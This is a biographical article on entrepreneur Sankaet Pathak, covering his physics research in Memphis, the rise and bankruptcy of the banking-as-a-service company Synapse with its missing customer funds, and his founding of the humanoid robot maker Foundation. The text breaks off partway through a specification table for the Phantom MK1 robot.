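# Sankaet Pathak's career, from the fintech company Synapse to the humanoid robot maker Foundation

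## Education in Memphis and the start of Synapse, to 2015

Sankaet Pathak is an Indian-American entrepreneur. In 2014 he co-founded Synapse, which connected financial apps to banks, and he ran it until its bankruptcy in 2024. That year he co-founded Foundation, a robotics company whose stated aim is to build a combat-ready humanoid robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers* (2026).

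### Studies and solar research

Pathak grew up in Rajasthan, in north-western India, and moved to Tennessee to start his undergraduate studies at the University of Memphis, according to *Founding Stories* (Pathak and Strange, 2019), an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The year of the move is uncertain, but he was doing research with Memphis physicists by 2010. Sources disagree slightly about his age. *Mobile in Memphis* (Capps, 2015) gave it as 25 in January 2015, while *The spectacular Synapse collapse* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025) gave it as 34 in March 2025.

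Capps interviewed Pathak while he was still a student, on a student visa. By then Pathak had a double major in computer engineering and mathematics, and he expected to finish a master's in computer engineering that spring. Later profiles, including FintechSV's *Sankeat Pathak, Founder/CEO Synapse*, add physics to the first degree and list the master's as electrical engineering. The two engineering fields overlap heavily, so the master's may differ only in label. The Org's *Sankaet Pathak* gives two incompatible education histories, with a bachelor's from the University of Mumbai in one paragraph and a bachelor's from Memphis in the next. The Mumbai degree is most likely an error, because Pathak describes arriving in Memphis as a new undergraduate.

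Much of his academic work was in physics. He joined the group of Joan Schmelz, a solar physicist then at Memphis. She studied the corona, the Sun's thin outer atmosphere, where temperatures reach millions of degrees. Hot gas there forms arches called coronal loops, which follow the Sun's magnetic field. Solar physicists disagreed about whether a loop is a single tube with one temperature across its width or a bundle of much thinner strands at different temperatures. The answer narrows down the possible explanations of how the corona gets so hot.

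The group worked largely with images from the Atmospheric Imaging Assembly, a set of telescopes on a NASA satellite with six filters for viewing the corona, each most sensitive to gas at a different temperature. Researchers can estimate how much gas a loop contains at each temperature by comparing its brightness through the filters. A narrow range of temperatures fits a single tube, and a broad one points to a bundle of strands. An early paper using this method, *Atmospheric Imaging Assembly Multithermal Loop Analysis* by Schmelz, Kimble and colleagues, listed Pathak as the sixth of seven authors. Three years later, Schmelz, Jenkins and Pathak concluded in *Atmospheric Imaging Assembly Observations of Coronal Loops* (2013) that the loops they examined could not be single tubes. The results were more mixed in 2015, when *The Coronal Loop Inventory Project*, with Pathak as second author, sorted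 19 loop segments from one region of the Sun. Two clearly had a single temperature, and six more could not be distinguished from single-temperature loops. Five needed a mixture of temperatures, and one showed both patterns. The researchers could not reliably separate the last five from the background.

The Org credits Pathak with more than 25 research papers, and FinextCon's *Sankaet Pathak* repeats the figure in nearly the same words, so the two are probably not independent. The figure looks too high. *Bibliography from ADS file* (2022) lists Schmelz's publications as they appear in the Astrophysics Data System, the standard index for astronomy. With its shortened author lists filled in, Pathak's name is on 17 entries from 2010 to 2015, made up of 14 journal articles and three abstracts for meetings of the American Astronomical Society. That is at least nine fewer than the profiles claim,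 even with the abstracts included. He is first author of one entry, a 2011 abstract. The list leaves out anything he may have written without Schmelz, but both profiles link the papers to the coronal loop research, which was Schmelz's subject.

Pathak told Capps that he had some long-term business ideas rooted in science. He said they would need a lot of money and that he would wait until he could invest his own capital.

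### Two origin stories

Pathak has given two accounts of how Synapse began. The older one starts at the Memphis Italian Festival, which he attended with his friend Bryan Keltner in about 2013. They had to leave the grounds to pay for a ticket, according to *Two college students create app that saves time and money* (2014), an article in the university's student newspaper, The Daily Helmsman. Capps instead describes the pair buying snacks at a charity event and learning that card fees reduced the proceeds. Pathak told Russell, in the University of Memphis article *The Next Big Thing*, that the vendors would not take cards because the fees were too high.

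In the second account, which Pathak and Strange gave in 2019, Pathak had just arrived from India without a US driver's license or a Social Security card. He had to go to a bank branch in person to open an account, receive payments and get a debit card, and he met new obstacles each time. According to this account, he started Synapse to help companies build better financial services. FintechSV tells the same story and adds that he was thinking of the fifth or more of American adults who have poor or limited credit histories.

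Both things could have happened, but the festival is the better-supported explanation of the first product. The festival story appears in the student newspaper, Capps's interview and Russell's article, all from the period when the company was selling a way to pay. The bank branch story became prominent later, when Synapse was selling the systems behind bank accounts.

### Keltner and SynapsePay

Pathak and Keltner had met through mutual friends in about 2011, The Daily Helmsman reported. They formally chartered the company in April 2014, with Pathak as chief executive. Keltner's exact duties are less clear. He explained the pricing to reporters, and Pathak told Capps that Keltner's chance meeting with a customer while working at a Target store led to introductions to the first two investors. Some sources name a third founder, but they disagree on who it was. High Ground News' *Startup offers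 new way to pay in Memphis* includes Jereme Cavallo, while Clay's *How Much Did Synapse Raise?*, a much weaker source from a sales-data company, includes Akl Fahed. All of these accounts include Keltner.

Their product, SynapsePay, was a phone app for paying local businesses. Pathak compared it to a prepaid debit card: "You just load the amount and spend." A customer linked a bank account and loaded money, then paid for a meal on the phone and showed the server the confirmation. The restaurant never saw the customer's bank details, which the founders presented as the app's main security advantage.

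The other selling point was price. Keltner told High Ground News that a merchant would pay 25 cents on a $100 sale, compared with $3 to $5 with a card. SynapsePay could charge so little because it bypassed the card networks and moved money through the automated clearing house (ACH), the system US banks use for routine transfers between accounts. According to Capps, Synapse collected the money in a single account of its own and paid everyone from there. Independent Bank, a local lender, handled the transactions.

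The app had about 270 users in October 2014. It launched officially in November with about 30 merchants, most of them restaurants. By January 2015 Pathak was reporting about 50 merchants, around 800 customers over 90 days, and roughly half a million dollars moved in 60 days. Those are the company's own numbers. They work out to more than $600 per customer in two months, which is high for restaurant spending, so larger transfers probably made up much of the total. By May the company was processing payments for rental and payroll groups, crowdfunding platforms and currency exchanges.

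### The fellowship and the seed round

The University of Memphis supported SynapsePay early on with workspace at its Crews Center for Entrepreneurship, which housed student startups. Waddell's *Top of the class* reported that in December 2014 Pathak joined the university's first class of Entrepreneurship Fellows, chosen by a committee that had interviewed ten candidates. Each fellow received a stipend to develop a company at the Center under its director, Mike Hoffmeyer. Hoffmeyer, who had already tried three payments startups without great financial success, told Capps he was "profoundly jealous" of the investors Synapse had found.

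In May 2015 the university announced that Pathak had secured $700,000 in seed funding, an early round of outside investment. University of Memphis' *UofM Student Secures Funding for Start-Up Payment Company* (2015) named three local investors:

- Doug Marchant, chief executive of Unified Health Services, had co-founded Concord EFS, a payments processor that First Data later bought for $7 billion.
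- Jeff Webb was the founder and chief executive of Varsity Brands, which sells products and programs to schools and colleges.
- Hilliard Crews, chair of Shelby Group International, had given $1 million to help establish the Crews Center and had taken part in choosing its fellows.

Marchant and Webb were already backing the company when it launched in November 2014, although High Ground News' *Payment system startup receives new round of funding* called them new investors. It is therefore unclear how much of the $700,000 was new money in May. Clay dates the round to March.

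Marchant's involvement mattered more than the cash because few people in Memphis knew the payments business better. He said he had researched the payment process before deciding the app was needed.

### Was the first product a bank?

In 2014 and 2015, the student newspaper, High Ground News, Capps and the university all described Synapse as a payment network. Some later profiles, such as Clay's *Who is the CEO of Synapse?* (2024), say instead that it started as a digital bank for underbanked consumers, whom ordinary banks serve poorly, and only later turned to business customers. The early reporting does not support this, and SynapsePay's sign-up requirements are stronger evidence against it. Users already needed a US bank account, so the app was of no use to people who could not get one.

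Synapse's shift toward business customers began in Memphis. In January 2015 it already had a working API, which let other companies' software send instructions to its own. By May it was offering "white-labeled" payment infrastructure, which other companies could build into their apps under their own names. The restaurant app was becoming one use of a system that Synapse could also sell.

Sometime after that January interview, the company moved to San Francisco. Schwartz and Garfinkle describe its first couple of dozen employees working from a palatial house in the city's Twin Peaks neighborhood, a scene that one of them likened to Silicon Valley in the movies. The company built its banking-as-a-service business there.

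### How banking as a service works

Many financial apps offer accounts without being banks. Getting a bank charter is slow and brings close government supervision, so an app usually relies on a partner bank, a licensed bank that holds its customers' money. The arrangement between them is called banking as a service. In Synapse's version, a middleman connected the app to the bank and collected fees, while the app got accounts to offer and the bank got deposits.

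Suppose an invented savings app called PocketJar has three customers. Ana deposits $500, Ben $300 and Chloe $200. The partner bank puts the whole $1,000 into one pooled account for PocketJar's customers instead of opening three separate accounts, and the middleman keeps a ledger of how much belongs to each person. The $500 Ana sees in the app is her entry in that ledger.

Now suppose Ana sends Ben $100 inside the app. No money moves at the bank, and the middleman just changes two lines. Then Chloe withdraws $50, so the bank has to send the money out and the middleman has to subtract $50 from her line. Finally, the bank deducts a $30 fee from the pool, and the middleman fails to record it.

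| Event | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Ledger total | Money at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers deposit money | $500 | $300 | $200 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ana sends Ben $100 | $400 | $400 | $200 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Chloe withdraws $50 | $400 | $400 | $150 | $950 | $950 |
| Bank takes an unrecorded $30 fee | $400 | $400 | $150 | $950 | $920 |

The customers believe they have $950, but the bank has $920, a shortfall of $30. None of the three can see it, because the app displays the ledger, which looks fine. Catching it requires reconciliation, which means regularly comparing the ledger with the bank's balance and tracing every difference. That would take a minute here, but with millions of customers, several partner banks and transfers constantly in progress, it is a serious accounting job, and a small untraced error can be repeated many times.

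Federal deposit insurance does not solve this problem. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, repays depositors up to a legal limit when an insured bank fails. If PocketJar's partner bank failed, the FDIC could treat Ana, Ben and Chloe as separate depositors, provided the records showed what each owned. The insurance would cover the $920 the bank owed them.

If the middleman fails instead, the bank is still open and still has the $920. The FDIC pays nothing, because no insured bank has failed. The bank knows the money belongs to PocketJar's customers, but it may not know how to divide it, because the middleman kept the ledger. Until someone rebuilds a reliable record, the bank risks paying Ana with Ben's money, so it may freeze the whole pool. The FDIC doesn't insure the missing $30 either, because it isn't on deposit at any bank.

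Customers had little reason to suspect any of this. Schwartz and Garfinkle note that apps using Synapse could advertise FDIC protection even though the money had to pass through intermediaries before it reached an insured bank. Most users of those apps had never heard of Synapse.

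## Running Synapse, from growth to bankruptcy, 2015 to 2024

### Growth and investors

Synapse's banking-as-a-service business eventually had roughly 100 client companies, through which it reached an estimated 10 million people. Its clients included Mercury, which offers accounts to startups; Dave, a banking app; and Yotta, a savings app that entered its customers in prize draws.

Counts of those users vary widely. Synapse reported close to 3 million in 2019, according to The Financial Technology Report. Forbes later reported 18 million for 2022, along with $76 billion in transactions. Pathak told Schwartz and Garfinkle that he could not confirm those numbers because he did not have the records.

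Investors put about $51 million into Synapse. Andreessen Horowitz led the largest round, $33 million in 2019, and took a board seat, according to Axios' *Synapse debacle cost some users their life savings* (2024). Trinity Ventures and Core Innovation Capital also invested. Pathak says Synapse was worth more than $2 billion at its peak, but the only support he has offered is a projected valuation from Citi. Schwartz and Garfinkle thought a valuation of $1 billion or more was likely.

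Much of Synapse's business depended on two companies, Evolve Bank & Trust and Mercury. Evolve, a regional bank based in Arkansas, became a partner bank in April 2017. Pathak got on well with its chairman, Scot Lenoir, who had attended the University of Memphis three decades before him. Mercury, the biggest client, brought in around 60% of Synapse's revenue at its peak. Synapse was vulnerable because Evolve and Mercury could deal with each other directly and avoid paying its fees as middleman.

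### The Forbes investigation

In April 2020 Forbes published an investigation of Pathak's management, based on interviews with 13 current and former employees and six customers. They said he had a bad temper and kept too many decisions to himself. He twice fired people on the spot and tried to rehire them minutes later, according to Fintech Nexus' *Synapse Sees Significant Growing Pains*. Interviewees also said that Synapse hired cheaply and that this hurt its clients.

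Forbes also cited anonymous reviews on the employment site Glassdoor that called Pathak verbally "abusive." Anyone could have written these reviews, so they carry less weight than the interviews. Forbes also cited a lawsuit in which three former employees alleged sex and age discrimination at Synapse and claimed that Pathak refused to pay his head of sales while she was on maternity leave. The outcome of the lawsuit is unclear.

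Two months later Synapse laid off as many as 63 people, more than half of its San Francisco staff, according to *Synapse Lays Off Half of its Full-Time Staff* (Renton, 2020). The company said it wanted to grow in Texas to get through the economic downturn.

Half a dozen former employees made similar complaints to Schwartz and Garfinkle in 2025, though some may also have spoken to Forbes. One, who had good experiences with Pathak, worried that he hired very junior engineers and gave them little senior oversight. Another described "crippling levels of tech failure." The complaints about engineering matter more than the ones about his temper, because Synapse's main job was to keep an accurate ledger of other people's money.

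Pathak dismissed the lawsuit and the online reviews as "cancel culture" and declined to comment on the engineering complaints. He said he had initially criticized himself after the collapse but had since decided that "how I was running Synapse was the right way."

### Ledger discrepancies and the 2023 board dispute

Seven former employees told The Information that Synapse's board and business partners had known for at least two years that its ledger did not match the partners' records. In November 2022, Evolve's open banking controller and Synapse's controller, Victor Medeiros, emailed about discrepancies of hundreds of millions of dollars. Mikula (2025) reported the exchange in his newsletter, Fintech Business Weekly, under the title *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout*. That much money was not necessarily missing, since a transfer in progress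 can appear in one set of books before the other. But both companies knew of a serious reconciliation problem about a year and a half before the collapse.

At some point Medeiros estimated a shortfall and moved some of Synapse's own money to fill it, leaving a gap of $3 million, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Collapse Reportedly Target of Criminal Grand Jury Probe*. Kroll, an outside consulting firm, checked the books and told the board his estimate was correct. The board demanded that Synapse close the gap immediately, but Synapse replied that it could not afford to.

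In 2023 the board knew that the discrepancies were piling up and discussed removing Pathak. Angela Strange, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who had interviewed him for the firm's website in 2019, argued for keeping him because she believed founders were best placed to run their companies. The board kept him. The Information reported this account and attributed Strange's argument to one unnamed person close to the matter.

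Pathak says that in November 2022 he had lined up about $100 million in new funding and was pursuing a bank charter for Synapse. In court filings, he said "certain investor directors" vetoed the funding. The investors either declined to comment or did not respond.

### The break with Evolve and Mercury

In 2023 Synapse began offering a "cash management program" through a subsidiary, Synapse Brokerage. Synapse promoted it as a way to give customers more deposit insurance by spreading their money across several banks. The program also made the ledger much harder to keep.

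The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces consumer finance law, later described the arrangement in its *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025). A customer's wages might arrive at Evolve, which still received direct deposits. Synapse would then move the money through Synapse Brokerage to a pooled account at AMG National Trust Bank or another partner. If the customer bought groceries with a debit card, Evolve processed the purchase, but if she paid rent by transfer, a third bank, Lineage, sent the money. Synapse had to track her balance across these steps and keep its ledger consistent with every bank's records.

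Synapse's relationship with Evolve was already failing. Pathak says Evolve was trying to poach his customers. Evolve says it had long planned to work directly with financial apps and had told Synapse so a year in advance.

In September 2023 Synapse told Evolve that it had found discrepancies of about $13 million in customer accounts at the bank. It alleged that Evolve had been paying itself fees out of customer money, including fees it was not owed. Evolve replied that it had given Synapse the details of every fee and that Synapse was supposed to charge each one to the right app or customer. Both sides accept that Evolve deducted fees, but they disagree about whether it was entitled to all of them and who should have accounted for them.

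On September 25, Evolve declared Synapse in breach of contract. It also withheld monthly payments totaling more than $40 million, according to court filings. Two days later, Pathak sent a seven-page letter accusing the bank of "persistent negligence" and of misappropriating customer funds. In the same letter, he acknowledged that Synapse may have wrongly received $3.25 million from customer accounts. Synapse agreed to repay a little more than half, and Evolve agreed in October to cover the rest.

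Mercury left at almost the same time, moving more than $3 billion in deposits out of Synapse to work directly with Evolve. It said its experience with Synapse had shown the value of dealing with banks directly. Pathak estimated that Mercury then made up about 35% of Synapse's business. Within days, he laid off more than 100 people, 40% of the staff. The remaining employees had to quickly find new places to hold customers' deposits, an effort one employee called "the most haphazardly put-together thing I've ever seen."

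### Bankruptcy and frozen accounts

Synapse filed for Chapter 11 on April 22, 2024. Chapter 11 lets a company try to reorganize or sell itself under court supervision, and Synapse already had a buyer, the payments company TabaPay. The sale depended on Synapse and Evolve settling their dispute and making sure the accounts at Evolve held all the money they should. They could not agree, and TabaPay withdrew. Its president, Rodney Robinson, told Schwartz and Garfinkle that all the parties had been willing to help cover the shortfall until they learned how large it was.

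On May 11 Evolve lost access to the online dashboard that showed customers' balances, which the CFPB said Synapse had failed to maintain. Synapse also stopped sending its daily ledger reports. Evolve froze all customer activity that day, and Lineage imposed a freeze too. Customers could not use their debit cards, withdraw savings or receive their wages. The freezes tied up more than $200 million.

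Four days later the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to liquidate Synapse or put someone else in charge. Judge Martin Barash removed Pathak and the other managers from decision-making, and Schwartz and Garfinkle report that the court cited "gross" mismanagement. That is a serious judgment on how the company was run, but not a finding that Pathak committed fraud or owes anyone money. He had already co-founded his robotics company, which was raising money during the bankruptcy.

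Jelena McWilliams, a partner at the law firm Cravath and a former chair of the FDIC, became the trustee on May 24, according to Cravath's *U.S. Bankruptcy Court Appoints Jelena McWilliams as Chapter 11 Trustee for Synapse* (2024). Cravath (2024) told the court that she began talking that same evening to Pathak and another former Synapse officer, Tracey Guerin. Her priority was to restore customers' access to their money. AMG started paying customers in May, and Evolve and Lineage followed in June, but some payouts took more than eight months.

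### The shortfall

McWilliams put the partner banks' combined shortfall at $65 million to $96 million. Other figures differ, partly because they measure different things. One comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerages.

| Source | Shortfall | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| McWilliams | $65–96 million | All partner banks |
| CFPB | $60–90 million | McWilliams's work |
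| FINRA | About $92 million | One bank, apparently Evolve |
| Customers' lawsuits | $85 million | Customer funds unaccounted for |
| Early bankruptcy filings | About $46 million | $265 million owed, $219 million held |

Pathak blames Evolve, citing the fees it deducted and Mercury's departure, when he says nearly $50 million too much moved to Mercury's new accounts at Evolve. If he is right, that transfer included money belonging to other apps' customers. He has publicly alleged a total of about $92 million, close to FINRA's figure. But FINRA's figure is only the difference between the ledger and the bank's balance, so the match does not show that he is right about the cause.

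Evolve calls Pathak's account "simply not true." The bank says that only Synapse could track each customer's money and that it failed to do so. Evolve also says most of the disputed money had already moved to other partner banks. Lineage and AMG have called its suggestion that they hold large amounts of customer money "irresponsible and disingenuous." Mercury says it investigated Pathak's claim and found no evidence for it. However, Fintech Business Weekly's *What Can We Learn From Banking Policy In Trump’s First Term?* gives that claim some support, reporting that Evolve had acknowledged the excess transfer internally.

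McWilliams measured the gap but did not take a side or meaningfully explain its cause. The bankruptcy court did not test Pathak's claims.

According to the CFPB, both Synapse and Evolve knew by September 2023 of a deficit of tens of millions of dollars at Evolve. Synapse only started moving customers' money out of Evolve and into the new program in October, so the move cannot have created that deficit. The discrepancies in the November 2022 email also predate Mercury's departure, so an excess transfer to Mercury might account for much of the missing money but not all of the bookkeeping trouble.

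Evolve's records have problems too. During an audit in early 2024, the bank listed the accounts it believed it held for Synapse. Synapse's lawyer replied that 113 of them were missing from Evolve's daily data feed and that Synapse had not opened them. The list also left out 29 accounts that the lawyer thought should be there. The two companies could not agree on which accounts existed or how much was in them.

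Determining how much of the loss each company caused would take a full reconciliation across all the partner banks. McWilliams estimated in January 2025 that this would cost several million dollars, and nobody wanted to pay. Evolve offered in March to fund it if the other banks shared their data, but no complete public reconciliation has followed. The available evidence does establish that customers' money was missing and that Synapse's ledger did not match the banks' records.

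Pathak drew a broader lesson from the collapse, telling Schwartz and Garfinkle that "people fail, and systems run by people fail" and that avoiding this would take a system run mostly by machines. This is an odd defense because Synapse's ledger was already software.

### What Yotta's customers got back

Yotta's customers were among the worst affected. In June 2024 its chief executive, Adam Moelis, said that 85,000 of them could not access a combined $112 million. In November he said the banks were offering $11.8 million, or about 18 cents on the dollar, to 13,725 customers who had deposited $64.9 million in total.

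That works out to an average deposit of about $4,730 and an average offer of about $860. The remaining $53.1 million is more than half of the shortfall, even by the highest estimate.

Individual payouts varied widely. Kayla Morris had put $280,000 from the sale of her house into Yotta, and described it as 15 years of savings. At the average of 18%, she would have received about $51,000, but she was offered $500, less than 0.2% of her money. The banks have paid what they believe they owed, according to American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*. A customer's payout therefore probably depended on which bank held her money, or was supposed to hold it, and on that bank's records.

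Yotta sued Evolve in September 2024, accusing it of fraud and negligence. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 because Yotta should have named Synapse as a defendant too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Evolve Bank Dodges Yotta Suit Over Synapse-Linked Funds Misuse* (2026). The ruling therefore did not settle who lost the money. In May 2026 Yotta agreed to pay a $1 million penalty to California, whose regulator had concluded that it falsely advertised its accounts as FDIC-insured.

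### The $46 million for victims

Synapse could not compensate anyone. Banking Dive quoted an expert saying the company had no money left even to pursue further recoveries. Customers' best remaining hope was the CFPB's Civil Penalty Fund, which pools fines from companies that break consumer finance laws and uses them to compensate victims. Victims can draw on it only if the company that harmed them has received a fine, however small.

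On August 21, 2025, the CFPB accused Synapse of failing to keep adequate records of where customers' money was and to reconcile those records with the banks'. Synapse, by then under McWilliams's control, agreed to settle. The court entered the judgment on September 12 with a penalty of $1, which was enough to open the fund, according to the CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc.*

The fund set aside $46,248,291 for Synapse's victims on November 28, 2025. The money comes from fines paid in other cases, so neither Pathak nor Evolve is paying it. The CFPB did not explain how it chose the amount. Mikula noted that it is close to the $46 million gap in the early bankruptcy filings but warned that this may be a coincidence. The amount is less than the $53.1 million that Yotta's customers alone were missing in November 2024, so it may not cover the victims' losses unless the banks have paid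 those customers substantially more since.

The CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund* explains that after setting money aside, the agency must identify the victims and distribute the payments. It also has to work out what each person lost, which is difficult when the main record is Synapse's ledger. The payments still appeared to be pending in early December 2026.

That is slow, but not unusually slow. Mikula (2025), in *Water Station Founder, ex-Jefferies Manager Indicted In Alleged SBA-Linked Ponzi Scheme*, found that payments in 53 earlier CFPB cases began an average of 682 days after judgment, with a median of 504. Synapse payments would begin in late January 2027 if they took the median time, or in late July 2027 if they took the average.

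### Investigations and Pathak's legal position

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any prosecutor or regulator has charged Pathak over Synapse, or that any court has found him personally liable. The CFPB sued only the company. In September 2025, FINRA charged two former officers of Synapse Brokerage, Jeffrey Stanley and Mark Paverman, according to American Banker's *FINRA has charged Synapse Brokerage leaders with misconduct*. FINRA did not charge Pathak. It accused Stanley of failing to supervise the cash management program, including by letting Synapse open accounts and move money without proper permission from customers. The charges against Paverman concern record-keeping and a false statement to FINRA.

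Federal prosecutors in New York had opened a criminal investigation by October 2024 into possible crimes at Synapse, including accounting fraud and wire fraud. A grand jury subpoenaed Medeiros, whom no one has accused of wrongdoing. Pathak said in early 2025 that prosecutors had not contacted him. No charges are publicly known.

The other is a proposed class action from March 2026 against Synapse, its brokerage and former executives, reported by Keely (2026) in *Failed Fintech Synapse Is Sued Over Missing Customer Funds*. The plaintiffs allege misrepresentation and mismanagement, but it is unclear whether Pathak is a defendant.

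Mikula also reported that Pathak borrowed $320,000 from Synapse a few months before it filed for bankruptcy. Mikula listed the loan among several matters that McWilliams could have pursued on behalf of Synapse's creditors but did not. It is unclear what the loan was for or whether Pathak repaid it.

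## Founding Foundation and building the Phantom robot, 2024 to 2025

### Founders, date and names

Pathak co-founded Foundation in April 2024, the same month Synapse filed for bankruptcy, and became its chief executive. The founding date comes from Foundation's own fundraising pitch, according to a CNBC story republished by the New England news channel NECN. His co-founders were Arjun Sethi, who runs the venture capital firm Tribe Capital, and Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine Corps major who had earlier co-founded the security robot maker Cobalt Robotics. At Cobalt, LeBlanc raised $120 million, led a team of 250 and oversaw the company's sale, according to *From combat to space* (Oitzman, 2025).

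The online directory NeuronFeed dates the founding to May 2023, which is probably a mistake. It also reports that Foundation delivered its first production robot in roughly 13 months. That fits a start in April 2024 better, since Pathak planned to make the first deliveries in May 2025. A May 2023 start would put the delivery in June 2024, when the company was still raising its first money.

The company was called Foundation Robotics Labs in the 2024 pitch, and its website now lists the legal name Foundation Future Industries, Inc. Reporters and event organizers also call it Foundation Robotics or Foundation.

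Pathak explained his move into robotics in *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, an interview with Asplund for Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. He said he had wanted to build a hardware company a decade earlier and started Synapse because investors would only fund software. This is a third account of Synapse's origins, and it includes neither the festival nor the bank branch from the earlier ones. It is consistent with what he told Capps in 2015 about having science-based ideas that needed a lot of money.

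He also told Asplund that he had first wanted to sell only to the military. His long-term goal was for robots to build cities on other planets, and he thought the military was the best place for them to learn how. He said defense officials mostly wanted help with maintenance and logistics, which factories also needed, so Foundation decided to serve both.

### The General Motors claims

In June 2024 Foundation was looking for the last $1 million of an $11 million round. Someone shared its pitch with an email group of about 1,500 startup executives and investors, and CNBC obtained the documents. They contained several claims about General Motors (GM), which the carmaker rejected.

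| Foundation's claim | GM's answer |
|---|---|
| GM had committed to invest | GM had not invested and had no plans to |
| GM would be the first customer, with a targeted $300 million order | GM had no agreement to order robots |
| GM had agreed to let Foundation collect data in its factories | GM had not allowed any data collection |

GM acknowledged meeting Foundation executives a few times, but its spokesman, Darryll Harrison, said it had "never had an agreement of any kind" with the company and called any claims to the contrary "fabricated." LeBlanc confirmed GM's account and said he was embarrassed that the marketing materials existed. Sethi declined to comment, and Pathak did not respond.

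Pathak was running the company, but it is unclear who wrote the pitch, so the episode does not prove that he personally made false claims. The $300 million "target" might have been wishful thinking about early talks. The claim about data is harder to excuse because Foundation described it as already happening: "Our team is in their Mexico factory this week."

The story broke at a bad time for Pathak. That same week he had told a creditors' hearing that Synapse may have mixed customers' money with its own operating funds, according to PYMNTS's *Is Former Synapse CEO Already Moving on With a Robotics Startup?*

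### Funding and the purchase of Boardwalk

Pathak announced the $11 million pre-seed round in August 2024. Tribe Capital was the main investor, and The Information had reported in June that Tribe had committed $10 million. If that figure is right, nearly all the money came from a firm run by one of Foundation's founders, so the round was weak evidence that outside investors believed in the company.

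The announcement still angered some people who had followed Synapse's collapse. American Banker's *Former Synapse CEO raises $11 million for his new robotics startup* quoted Todd Baker of Columbia University, who found it incredible that investors would fund someone who "just walked away from the bomb crater he created." Michele Alt, a partner at Klaros Group, compared Pathak to other executives who had succeeded after leading companies into bankruptcy.

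Pathak predicted that Foundation would have a walking humanoid by the end of 2024. According to Entrepreneur Loop's *Founder of Failed FinTech Raises $11M for Robotics Startup*, he also said its machine learning models already surpassed those of self-driving cars. That claim is hard to believe because the company was four months old.

Foundation then bought another robotics company, Boardwalk Robotics. Chipsilicon's *Phantom MK1*, an anonymous directory entry, dates the purchase to December 2024, and Wilkins (2026), in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*, also gives the year as 2024. The price is unclear.

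Boardwalk's clearest contribution was its military research work. Boardwalk holds four federal contracts worth $3.22 million in total, according to Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026). The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* describes one Air Force award of about $1.8 million that Foundation inherited through the purchase. The purchase may also have sped up work on the robot. Foundation credits its fast progress partly to acquiring AI software teams and actuator technology, according to eWeek's *This New Startup Plans to Deploy 50,000 Humanoid Robots by 2027*, but it is unclear how much of this came from Boardwalk.

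Foundation raised more money in early 2025, bringing its total to about $21 million, according to Sacra's *Foundation*. Some websites still list $11 million, probably because they count only the first round.

Later in 2025 Foundation tried to raise far more, seeking $100 million at a $1 billion valuation. Roddan and Mascarenhas reported this in *Ex-Synapse CEO’s Robot Startup Targets $1 Billion Valuation*, citing people who had spoken to the founders that week. Foundation was in talks with several investors, including the family office of a member of the Saudi royal family. The round probably did not close on those terms, since in 2026 The Next Web still put Foundation's total funding at roughly $21 million.

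Pathak had told Asplund that too much early money kills hardware companies. He said Tesla raised $100 million before delivering its first car, while the truck maker Nikola raised $700 million and delivered nothing. He said he would be prouder of spending less than $100 million to ship robots than of raising $2 billion "and then dying." His examples are weak evidence because he compared one famous success with a handful of failures. Companies can also fail because they raise too little.

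### Pathak's case for humanoid robots

Pathak argued that electric motors, cameras and processors had become so cheap and reliable that a new company could build a sturdy robot in a year or two instead of decades.

Pathak thinks AI removed the other obstacle after 2022. Before then, engineers typically had a robot photograph its surroundings, used software to label the objects, and wrote code for each response. This worked only where everything stayed in its expected place. Transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, made it practical to train one model that turns what the robot senses directly into movements. Such a model can learn from examples, so engineers don't have to write a rule for every situation. He concluded that robotics had become mainly a problem of collecting enough examples.

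Pathak chose a human shape because of what he saw on visits to factories. Lifting a car bumper takes two hands, and many jobs are in cramped spaces, where he says a wheeled robot turns too slowly. Factories also have to reorganize around a conventional industrial robot, which he says takes 12 to 18 months. A humanoid could instead replace a worker who quits. Some factories lose the equivalent of their whole workforce every one to two years, so openings would be frequent.

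These robots would then collect the data needed to improve the next ones. A Tesla is useful from the first day because a person can drive it while it records data. But nobody will want a factory robot on the production line if it cannot do its job, so it will collect no data.

Pathak's solution is to start with boring, repetitive jobs and use teleoperation as a backup. When the robot makes a mistake, a person corrects it by remote control, and the correction becomes training data. He does not think full-time teleoperation could work as a business. A robot working around the clock would need three operators a day, so 10,000 robots would need 30,000 operators. Foundation planned to lease each robot for about $100,000 a year, and three operators' wages could easily use that up.

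Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics lab at the University of California, Berkeley, told Focal News that the gap between what the market expects and what robots can do is "a decade or even more," rather than two or three years.

Pathak's own estimates partly support Loianno. He told Asplund that collecting enough data for a general-purpose model would probably take a decade. In the same interview, he also predicted thousands of humanoids in the following year and more than ten million within five years. Both predictions could be right only if humanoids become useful at narrow jobs long before they can do most things.

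This is possible, but it weakens the argument for a human shape. A humanoid that only moves bumpers has to compete with simpler, single-purpose machines. Its main advantage would be avoiding those 12 to 18 months of reorganization, so it would have to learn the job faster than that and then do it about as reliably as those machines.

His short-term forecast looks reasonable for the industry as a whole. The Next Web cites a Goldman Sachs projection that companies would ship 50,000 to 100,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026, but Foundation has accounted for very few of them.

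### The Phantom MK1

The Phantom MK1 is a black, faceless robot about the size of an adult. It has five-fingered hands and roughly 500 parts, which Foundation's staff put together by hand in San Francisco, according to Core Memory's *This Is*. Its published specifications are fairly consistent across sources:

| Feature | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Height | 175 cm |
| Weight | About 80 kg |
| Payload | 20 kg |
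| Top walking speed | 1.7 meters per second |
| Upper-body degrees of freedom | 19 |
| Main sensors | Eight cameras |
| Peak actuator torque | 160 newton-meters |
| Cost per robot | About $150,000 |

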